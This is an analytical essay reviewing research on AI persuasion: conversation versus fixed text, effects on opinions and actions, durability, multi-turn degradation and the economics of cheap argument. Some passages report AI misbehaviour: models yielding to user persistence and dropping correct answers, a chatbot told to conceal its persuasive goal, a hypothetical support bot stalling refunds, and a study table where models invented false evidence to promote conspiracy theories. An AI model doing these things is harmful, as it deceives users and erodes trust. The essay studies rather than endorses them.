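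In the *Levers* experiments, some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to one. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation moved it 2.9 points more than that. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that conversation is substantially more persuasive than a fixed text, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversation had a similar advantage over video. On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

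In both comparisons, the conversation was longer than the alternative. A video of 30 to 60 seconds has room for perhaps 150 words, while the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' main comparison typically wrote 614 words and the participants typed 68. The *Levers* conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes less than one. The conversation's advantage could come from the back-and-forth or just from the greater length.

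Two trials kept the material closer to equal, and neither found that conversation was better. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, assigned about 280 Americans to each of three groups. The first talked to GPT-4o about immigration, the second talked to another participant who could earn $1 for persuading them, and the third read a list of arguments. The model and the human persuaders could draw on the same list. The aim was to move people closer to the middle of a seven-point scale, whichever side they started on. All three groups moved that way, the readers most and the people who talked to another person least, but the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

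The amount of information varied here too, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that claims persuade. The list contained ten arguments, five on each side, while a typical AI conversation contained five and a typical human conversation three. The order of the three groups therefore matches the number of arguments they received. A list that covers both sides may also be unusually good at moving people to the middle, which would make it less useful to a campaign that wants them on one side.

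Walter found that, among people who talked to the model, those who heard more arguments changed their views less. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information and may have put people off. The cause could easily run the other way, with the model offering a fourth and fifth argument because the first three had failed.

The other trial took place around the American presidential election of 2024. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave registered voters a refutation of rumours about election fraud, then showed them real articles that repeated the rumours. Some voters read the refutation as an article, and others received the same content from a scripted chatbot. Voters who received the refutation believed the rumours less than people who had received unrelated material, by 0.32 points on a scale of 0 to 10. In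 a second survey about a week later, the difference was still 0.20. The article did about as well as the chatbot.

The evidence that the article and the chatbot worked about equally well is limited. Only 624 of the 5,432 voters were in the article group, and Linegar and colleagues say their design could detect only a large difference between the formats. The chatbot also had less freedom than most, since it had to work through two rumours in a fixed order. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes further research in which neither tailored messages nor conversations with a bot persuaded people better than a single basic argument.

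Together, these trials suggest that most of a conversation's effect comes from what the person reads in it. That fits the throughput test, where the model became less persuasive when it could write less, even though the conversation had as many turns as before. The missing experiment would give one group a long conversation and another group an article of the same length, about 1,900 words, which is roughly what the unrestricted model wrote over its six or seven turns. If the article persuaded people as well, that would suggest the back-and-forth adds nothing once someone is reading.

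Conversation might still help keep people reading. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could stop after two turns without losing their pay, yet they averaged seven. Walter's participants enjoyed talking to the model much more than reading the list and felt that it dealt better with their concerns, though neither predicted who changed their mind. Few people would choose to read a 1,900-word article about a policy they oppose, but people may well read that much in pieces if each piece answers something they have just said.

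For a deployer, the reader's time is a bigger constraint on conversation than the 17 cents, which is trivial if three extra points have any value. In the *Levers* figures for GPT-4o, the first minute, spent reading a text, gains about six points, and the next eight minutes, spent in conversation, add about three. A campaign that can get either eight minutes from one person or one minute from each of eight people would usually do better by giving the eight people a short text.

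That reasoning fails in some cases. No leaflet written in advance will cover exactly the five claims in the parents' group, or respond to a sixth. These trials measured the average change in opinion, so they provide little evidence about whether a person with an unusual objection got an answer to it.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns and charities usually want people to do something, such as vote, sign or give money. The evidence on whether long, fact-filled replies get people to act is less favourable.

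In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

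In the second experiment the researchers compared eight strategies. The information prompt was among the best at making people think well of the petition and the worst at making them sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan exactly how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in opinion very closely (a correlation of 0.87 across conditions in the first experiment) but had no detectable connection with signing (−0.15).

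The researchers also found no correlation between how well a condition changed opinions and how well it got signatures. That finding is less certain than the others because it rests on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15 conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 could still produce a measured one of 0.05.

The likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need 37 facts about it and may only need a reason to sign today, which longer and faster replies would do little to provide. Even so, the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people into the conversation matters more than the technique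 the model then uses.

The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts measured donations. After talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to explain what a donation concretely achieves, a kind of information that had worked well in getting people to act. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking to AI, and those who gave donated more.

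So AI's advantage extends to at least one real action, but a small one. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the paper overstates this result because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. The objection is fair, because the same firm's earlier campaigns for the charity had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and those donors were giving money they already had. The researchers also didn't test a slowed-down model on donations, so it isn't clear that throughput contributed to AI's success there.

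### How long the effect lasts

Most of the shift in opinion fades. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in the contest, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

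AI was therefore still ahead, by 1.5 points out of 100. At least a little of the original change was probably genuine, because people who had only been polite, or had told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, would have no reason to keep it up for ten months. AI's effect also didn't fade faster than the human persuaders', as it should have if long, fast replies worked only by giving people no time to think of objections. But the advantage is small, and a deployer who needed the full effect on election day would have to hold the conversation shortly before it, or hold several, though it is still unknown whether repeated conversations add up. The donation effect did not measurably last. When the participants received another £1 four and a half months later, those who had talked to AI or to a canvasser gave no detectably larger share of it than the control group.

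## Whether it matters that a model does not tire

The second premise of the argument from cost is that a model doesn't tire or lose its temper. People who say that arguing wears them out may mean that they argue worse the longer they go on, that they get angry, or that they give up. These are separate problems, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

People who comment online seem to write worse the longer a session lasts. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, divided a month of Reddit comments into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than an hour. Within a session, each comment was about 2% shorter than the one before, used slightly simpler language and drew fewer replies. When the researchers shuffled the order of the comments, the decline disappeared. *Dynamics of Content Quality in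 Collaborative Knowledge Production* (2017) reports a similar pattern on a question-and-answer site. When someone wrote four answers in a session, askers accepted about 36% of the first answers and less than 33.5% of the last.

These declines are small, and a shorter comment isn't necessarily a worse argument. Tiredness is also only one possible cause. People may begin with the question that interests them most, and Singer and colleagues didn't separate comments at the top of a discussion from those further down, where fewer people see them.

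The contest between AI and human experts is a more direct check because Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion itself. They found no decline in the human persuaders' later conversations. The canvassers averaged about 51 policy conversations each, often back to back, in daily sessions of up to four hours. Practice could have offset some tiredness, but even coaching barely improved the debaters, so practice alone probably didn't offset much.

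The slowed-down model is even better evidence that stamina explains little of AI's advantage in these experiments. It was as tireless as the unrestricted model, yet it only tied with the coached debaters, even though its conversations ran longer than theirs (6.4 turns compared with 4.7). It also wrote more, about 350 words per conversation compared with their 280, based on multiplying turns by average reply length.

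Fatigue was unlikely under these conditions, though, because no conversation could run past ten turns, the persuaders were well paid, and the people they argued with were paid too. It is more likely for the nurse in the parents' group, who has to answer a stranger for free after a day's work.

### Anger and giving up

Bad moods affect how people argue. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017) describes an experiment in which 667 people in the United States took a quiz and then commented on an article about the Democratic primaries. Some got an easy quiz, while others got one that was too hard to finish and learned that they had done worse than average. Some then found a civil discussion under the article, and others found three hostile comments. After an easy quiz and a civil start, 35% of participants' posts were offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke, compared with 68% after a hard quiz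 and a hostile start.

The hard quiz made people feel both more tired and angrier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that ordinary people behave worse after a frustrating experience unrelated to the argument. The same research found signs that bad moods carry over between discussions on CNN.com. Commenters with a clean record who had a post flagged as abusive were more likely to have another flagged in their next discussion.

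A model doesn't carry a bad mood from one conversation into the next, which should help it persuade as well as stay polite. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Replies that used very intense language were less likely to change the poster's mind.

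The evidence on why people give up is thinner. In The Varsity's *Student summer work the trials of charitable canvassing* (2014), a student describes quitting after six weeks of stressful quotas, when someone at the door became abusive. A canvassing manager told a Portland Mercury reporter that "most people quit." *Why Do Volunteer Content Moderators Quit?* (2022), a survey of people who moderate online groups, traces their distress to conflict with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and lack of time. These accounts mention quotas, abuse and conflict with colleagues more than the effort of arguing.

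Giving up may also be sensible. Tan and colleagues found that some back-and-forth improved a challenger's chances on ChangeMyView, but only up to a point. About one challenger in 3,000 succeeded after writing five replies to the same person, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. This doesn't prove that a sixth reply is useless, because anyone open to persuasion may have conceded by then. But a model probably gains little by writing a fiftieth reply to the same person. Its stamina is more useful for answering the thousandth person as carefully as the first.

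### How models wear down

Models do not tire, but they can still get worse during a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models usually complete from a single message and had a simulated user reveal the details gradually. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. The user says in one message that he makes 20 an hour, and in a later one that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to correct its answer to five.

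Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%, with a drop even in conversations of two turns. The models' best performance dropped only slightly, but they became much less reliable, so the same model could do well in one run and badly in another. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then rely too heavily on what they had already written.

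Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models, whose scores fell by between 13.7 points out of 100, for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 22.4, for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it got the whole task at once, but it lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Li and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, so the models' own words were part of the problem. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software tools but fell by 13 on programming tasks, presumably because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

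Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lose ability. Their method for correcting the misunderstanding substantially reduced the decline. *MARS-Bench* (2025), a test built on sports events, also suggests that the decline is avoidable. Spreading the same material over more turns made most models less accurate, but not the best ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

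Few arguments resemble a programming task, but the stranger in the parents' group could easily raise five claims one at a time. The closest test of that situation is *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 by the second follow-up. Claude Haiku's score fell by 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder to answer, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop. Still, a patient who judged the model by its first answer would trust the later ones too much.

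A deployer can reverse this decline by starting a new conversation, whereas the nurse needs a night's sleep to recover.

### Giving way to persistence

A model may also drop a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), just asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their correct judgments. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small models agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user repeated it over several rounds than when the user expressed it once.

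Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models into five falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. They pressed for up to 20 turns without offering any evidence. Every model from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In some conversations, saying that friends should trust each other was enough. The models from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at resisting such appeals but gave way to philosophical doubt. They would concede that their confidence only reflected their training, and then that they couldn't be sure of the fact.

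These results show that models can yield, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as yielding if it did so in any of five attempts, even if it only suspended judgment. The improvement within four months suggests that later models would hold out longer.

Changing one's mind isn't always a fault. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models went from disagreeing with the user to agreeing in 44% of five-turn conversations. The conversations were about matters of opinion, so some users may have made a good point.

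A model that concedes to a reason, rather than yielding to persistence, changes its answer because of what the other person said, and would not have changed it if they had only repeated themselves. An objection is weak evidence of a mistake, since people probably object more to wrong answers than to right ones. A model that treated objections as evidence would therefore correct some of its mistakes when challenged, but it would also abandon some correct answers.

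*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this on small open models with short factual questions. Telling a model it was wrong, without offering another answer, unsettled its correct answers but corrected almost none of its mistakes. One model got 81 questions wrong twice. Asking it again through the fifth turn corrected two of them, while giving it the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

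Models that appeared open to correction also abandoned many correct answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. Two of the model families mostly copied the user's answer word for word, following whatever the user asserted, true or false, rather than being convinced by it.

A chatbot's patience can make its answer worse if it gives way to repeated questions. Suppose someone politely asks for the sixth time for proof that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. A nurse may snap that she has already answered, and she would be right. The chatbot may reply courteously that the question is still open, which is false.

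Deployers who want a model to argue for one side may also find that its position softens during a debate. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models debated each other from assigned positions and filled in a questionnaire about their stance after every turn. Some models softened their stance, and a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it as the debate went on.

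### The person opposite

Even a model that sometimes loses track can outlast the person it is talking to. Suppose a customer wants a £20 refund and the company's chatbot keeps finding reasons to refuse. At the pace of the expert experiments, sixty turns would take 140 minutes. If the customer's time is worth £12 an hour, the conversation costs them £28, more than the refund. A human agent on the same wage would also cost the company £28, so the company would do better to give the refund early. The chatbot costs about $1.51 at frontier prices with caching, and far less with a small model. Low inference costs therefore remove one of the company's reasons to settle.

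That calculation describes an incentive, but the evidence that companies act on it is weak. The software developer Glyph (2026) argues in *Adversarial Communication* that businesses treat customer support as a cost and try to close cases quickly. This rewards a chatbot for making customers believe their problem is solved or making them give up. The essay is an opinion piece and includes no measurements. A company that wants to close cases quickly would also rather dismiss a customer than argue for two hours, and Glyph points out that customers remember being treated this way.

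Outlasting someone works best when they need something. The customer loses £20 by leaving, but someone tired of a political argument can close the window and keep their opinion. In the expert experiments, participants could leave after two turns, so a model had little chance of winning by exhausting them.

Customers could also use a model of their own. Glyph imagines people using one to appeal against a health insurer's refusals or to press a company to honour a warranty, so that neither side would tire, but expects the companies to keep their advantage, partly because they could choose to ignore all messages written by a machine.

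## Reputation: what a speaker risks by engaging

Some people who have the time and patience to argue still refuse because of how it would look. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the historian Deborah Lipstadt explains why she turned down television invitations to debate Holocaust deniers. She could have refuted them, but appearing beside them would have made denial look like one side of a legitimate debate.

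Conceding a point in public is risky too. The nurse in the parents' group is right to concede that measles deaths had fallen far before the vaccine arrived, but a parent skimming the thread may remember only that the nurse agreed with the stranger. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, an essay on public debate, compares such exchanges to college debating, where nobody expects the other team to admit defeat because both teams are trying to convince the judge. Online, the silent readers are the judges, and an arguer who has them in mind will be tempted to concede as little as possible.

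A speaker's own side may judge them most harshly for engaging with opponents. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler in which Americans judged members of their own party who engaged with contrary views. They tended to approve when the view came from a fellow party member but disapprove when the same view came from a member of the other party, so the penalty was mainly for associating with the other side. Stafford, in *The costs of being open-minded*, notes that following the wrong social media account or reading the wrong article could be enough to incur it.

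Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine*, a set of six studies with 2,421 participants, found that people generally like political allies who try to hear from opponents and understand them. The effect was large, at 0.83 standard deviations across all the available data. But participants liked these allies less when they seemed to validate the opponents' views or likely to adopt them. An ally who hears out the other side seems tolerant, but may seem disloyal after saying that it has a point. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence* reports a similar social penalty for people who tell their own side that they have mixed feelings. If this is right, conceding is the riskiest part of good faith, and listening is fairly safe. The nurse's colleagues might admire her patience with the stranger but still dislike a screenshot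 in which she agrees with him.

### Private chats and public replies

None of this applies to a model in a private chat, which has no colleagues or party and no other readers. The user can also admit a mistake without anyone they know finding out. Reason reports on a debate experiment in which people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts the ego less. But participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, so the cause could run the other way. People who had changed their minds may have preferred to think that only a machine could have persuaded them.

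A language model loses no standing by conceding in a private chat, but we can't predict from this whether it will concede. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at the Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. Sokol and colleagues, by contrast, talked models out of well-established facts within a few turns. How readily a model concedes depends on its training and instructions, and a campaign can tell its chatbot never to concede.

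Reputation matters again once a model replies in public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, publicly answers people's posts on the social network X. If a company's chatbot answered the stranger in the parents' group, it might make the five claims look more respectable, as Lipstadt feared her presence would do for Holocaust denial. A bad answer would also embarrass the company, and even a private answer can become public if someone shares a screenshot.

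The company may also have to pay for a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

How much a persuasive chatbot damages a campaign's reputation depends on what people find out about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal its persuasive goal. The notice alone did not harm the campaign, but participants who also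 saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to keep their instructions secret, even if they disclose that they use AI. A company that runs an everyday assistant faces a similar risk, because users who notice it trying to persuade them may leave.

### Whether people argue back

Listeners may also behave differently when they believe their opponent is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial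 position. People who thought they were talking to AI disagreed openly less often, used "but" and "however" less, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with something they think can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion than a person. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue end up less resistant to persuasion.

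Three variations on the experiment support this account. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a one-way message they couldn't answer, which suggests that the advantage came from the missing counter-arguments and had little to do with trust in AI. Tomaino gives no figures for the size of these effects, and few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the results may not carry over to politics.

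Chen and colleagues found no such effect when the topic was political. In their tuition experiment, the same chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the five-point scale immediately afterward and 0.018 points five weeks later. The standard error of the first figure is 0.033, so the true difference could plausibly be up to 0.065 points in either direction, less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect of 0.36.

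In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told participants they were talking to either an AI or an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no detectable difference between the labels. The labels also made no detectable difference to participants' use of argument connectives, the words that link one reason to another. This fits poorly with Tomaino's explanation, which depends on people arguing less with AI.

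The results may be consistent if they depend on whether an opponent seems open to persuasion. Tomaino and Jung compared AI with an ordinary participant, who might reconsider an opinion about exercise. Boissin and colleagues compared it with an expert, and few people expect to change an expert's mind. Their participants were also defending beliefs they already held with some confidence, which gave them a reason to argue whoever the opponent was. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some participants may not have believed a chatbot that called itself human. Disbelief is less likely to explain Boissin and colleagues' result. In their expert group, 45% of participants wrote something showing that they thought they had talked to a person and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI made no difference.

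A more recent experiment found that a model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory more when it was presented as a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had expected the AI label to work better, partly because they thought a correction from a machine would threaten a person's self-image less. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a model presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points out of 100 under the AI label and by 13.8 under the human label. Participants also found the supposed AI less neutral and more threatening to their self-image.

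The true gap may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, about a third of those given the human label. If the doubters were also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but could still have been more suspicious in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI since Boissin and colleagues collected their data, and that they are especially wary of it on health topics.

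In real use a label may make no difference because people already know they are talking to a chatbot, but they do resist when they learn that somebody is using it to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, including the group that saw no label. Opinion moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with the AI notice. Among participants who had read the instructions, it moved by only 6.3 points, and they reported more counter-arguing.

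Tomaino's results also suggest another possible reason the model lost 4.2 points in the throughput test. A long reply that arrives in less than a second is a strong hint that a machine wrote it. Slowing the model down and shortening its replies may have made this less obvious, so people argued back more. Any such effect probably explains only a small part of the loss, since Boissin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found no effect of the label.

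### What a listener can infer from a claim

People can learn something from a speaker's willingness to make a claim, apart from the reasons given for it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell able applicants from the rest. A degree can identify the able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful, but only if they find it easier to get than others do.

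A speaker's reputation can also give readers a reason to believe a claim. Suppose a member of the parents' group posts that the local clinic has run out of vaccine. Half the people who might post this have phoned the clinic and are right 95% of the time. The other half are guessing and are right 50% of the time. Posting earns a member 10 points of standing, but a member whose post is wrong loses 50. A guesser would gain 10 points but expect to lose 0.5 × 50 = 25, and so keeps quiet. Someone who has phoned expects to lose only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and so posts. A reader who understands these incentives can be 95% confident in the post without phoning anyone.

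If mistakes carry no penalty, the guessers post too, and the reader's confidence falls to 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. A penalty above 200 points is too large, because even people who have phoned the clinic stay silent. Many of the risks that keep the nurse quiet also deter informed people as much as guessers. For example, a friend who resents her for talking to the stranger will resent her whether or not she is right about measles.

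When she spends an hour and forty minutes on an answer, though, the other parents can infer that she cares about the subject and probably believes what she writes, because few people would work that long on something they thought was false. A language model can write an equally long answer for a few cents, so the length of its answer doesn't support the same inference.

A speaker who risks nothing by lying can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how informative depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. Suppose a shop knows how much a customer should spend on a bicycle, but wants the customer to spend £100 more. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The customer can't trust an exact figure, because the shop would inflate it. In the standard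 version of the model, the most the shop can credibly say is whether the right amount is below or above £300. A customer who hears "below" spends £150, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" spends £650. If the right amount is exactly £300, the shop would like a sale of £400, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the shop wanted customers to spend £250 too much, they would learn nothing from its advice.

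A chatbot's advice is cheap talk in this sense whenever the user can't check it and nobody is penalized for a mistake. Its value then depends on what the deployer wants. Users have some reason to believe a company that benefits when its answers are right, but no reason to take the word of a campaign that wants the same vote from everyone, whatever the facts. They may not know which they are dealing with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants found out, and they reasonably gave the chatbot's arguments less weight.

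### Whether a model can give testimony

The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that people who tell us something take responsibility for its truth. On that view, text from a model isn't testimony. The model hasn't witnessed anything, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it writes, though the Air Canada case suggests that people can sometimes hold its deployer responsible.

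A speaker's reputation matters most when a claim is hard to check. If a nurse tells parents that she has vaccinated 2,000 children and never seen a serious reaction, she gives them evidence they couldn't find for themselves, and they know whom to blame if it is false. A model that wrote the same sentence would be making it up. If the nurse cites the number of measles cases before 1963, her word hardly matters, because anyone can look the number up.

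On this reply, arguments can be judged on their merits. A proof is equally good whoever wrote it, and Boissin and colleagues think people were persuaded by their chatbot's facts and evidence, however the chatbot was labelled. But a change of mind doesn't show that someone has weighed the reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons, which can help people understand a question, from deferring to the model, which can prevent them from understanding it. In one of their studies, participants trusted human advisers more than models, yet models persuaded them just as well. This could be because the models' reasons convinced them or because they deferred to the models.

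People also find it hard to ignore an argument's source. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote a comment biased people's judgments about fallacies more than those of language models. And most readers have to take some of an argument's premises on trust.

A good track record could justify trusting a model even if no reputation is at stake, just as people rely on thermometers because their past readings were right. But a deployer can rewrite the system prompt overnight, and a good record under the old instructions is weak evidence about answers under the new ones.

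The Argument quotes a broader complaint from the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who has become cynical about debate because a model can produce a "cogent-sounding argument in favor of virtually any position". His worry makes sense in terms of probability. Suppose 80% of true positions and 20% of false ones once had a persuasive written defence. A reader who thought a position 50% likely to be true could raise that to 80% after finding such a defence. If every position has one, finding it leaves the reader at 50%.

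The essay replies to Weisenthal that nobody has to judge an argument alone, because readers can compare it with the best case on the other side. When both sides can use AI to polish their writing, the quality of their arguments should matter more. One of the magazine's readers objects that models are better at smooth prose than at rigour. Hiding a flaw behind good writing used to be a rare skill, and this reader finds it harder to say exactly what is wrong with an argument written with AI's help. The reader concedes that better models might instead find the strongest version of each argument, which would favour whoever was right.

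Stafford is more hopeful. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a comment in which he argues that if AI persuades people by producing facts, it can persuade them only of what someone can reasonably claim. That limit is loose because a persuader can choose which facts to mention. Comparing both sides would tighten it, but that takes time. The unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words in each conversation, and reading a case of that length for each side would take about 16 minutes at 240 words a minute, without checking any facts. A reader could ask another model to check them, but would then have to decide whether to rely on that model.

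## Whether cheap argument is honest argument

Even if a language model can answer every point in full because someone else pays for the compute, it doesn't follow that the model will argue honestly.

There is some reason to hope that cheap argument will be honest. The nurse in the parents' group could have saved an hour and a half by refuting the autism claim and dismissing the other four. If a full answer ran to 400 words, a model that took the same short cut would save its deployer less than two cents, so saving effort is no longer a reason to leave evidence out. But people also take short cuts because short cuts win arguments. Attacking the weakest of five claims can make the stranger look foolish in front of the other parents, and cheap computing doesn't make that less tempting.

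Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that honesty is often a winning strategy too. On this view, the easiest way to get people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, and the easiest way to do that is to propose something that really is and show them the evidence. Binder compares a good persuader to a market maker, a trader who profits by making it easier for others to buy and sell. Lyndon Johnson gained power in the US Senate partly by treating all 203 committee seats as tradable. He persuaded senators to swap seats so that more of them got the committees they wanted, and they knew they owed this to him, though many disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals of this kind, and could be extremely persuasive without misleading anyone.

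Binder's argument works best when the persuader can choose what to propose. Johnson could look for a different trade for each senator, but a campaign has one candidate and wants the same vote from everyone, including people who would be better off under the opponent. Binder also warns that honest persuasion can be dangerous. Each person may gain from dealing with a powerful AI while wishing it had less power. Anyone who refuses to deal with it gives up the whole benefit and hardly slows the AI down.

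Low prices help dishonest deployers as well. A false sentence costs as much to generate as a true one of the same length, and checking that a sentence is true costs extra. At the prices given earlier, a web search before each reply raises the cost of a six-turn conversation from 17 cents to 62. A deployer that cares about accuracy can easily afford the extra 45 cents, but others can save money by skipping the searches. Checking what models write is therefore better evidence of how honestly they argue than token prices are.

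### Persuading people of falsehoods

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking to a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also strengthen such beliefs. Each of 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. They allowed the model to invent evidence in every study except one, where they told it to use only accurate arguments.

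| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
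| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Standard GPT-4o argued for the theories about as readily as the version without safeguards, and on average neither version was clearly better at arguing for the truth. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence that it does, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99. Participants also rated the model higher for its arguments and for telling them something new when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, and they rated it no more biased.

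The truth did have one advantage, which was that it produced large shifts more often. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

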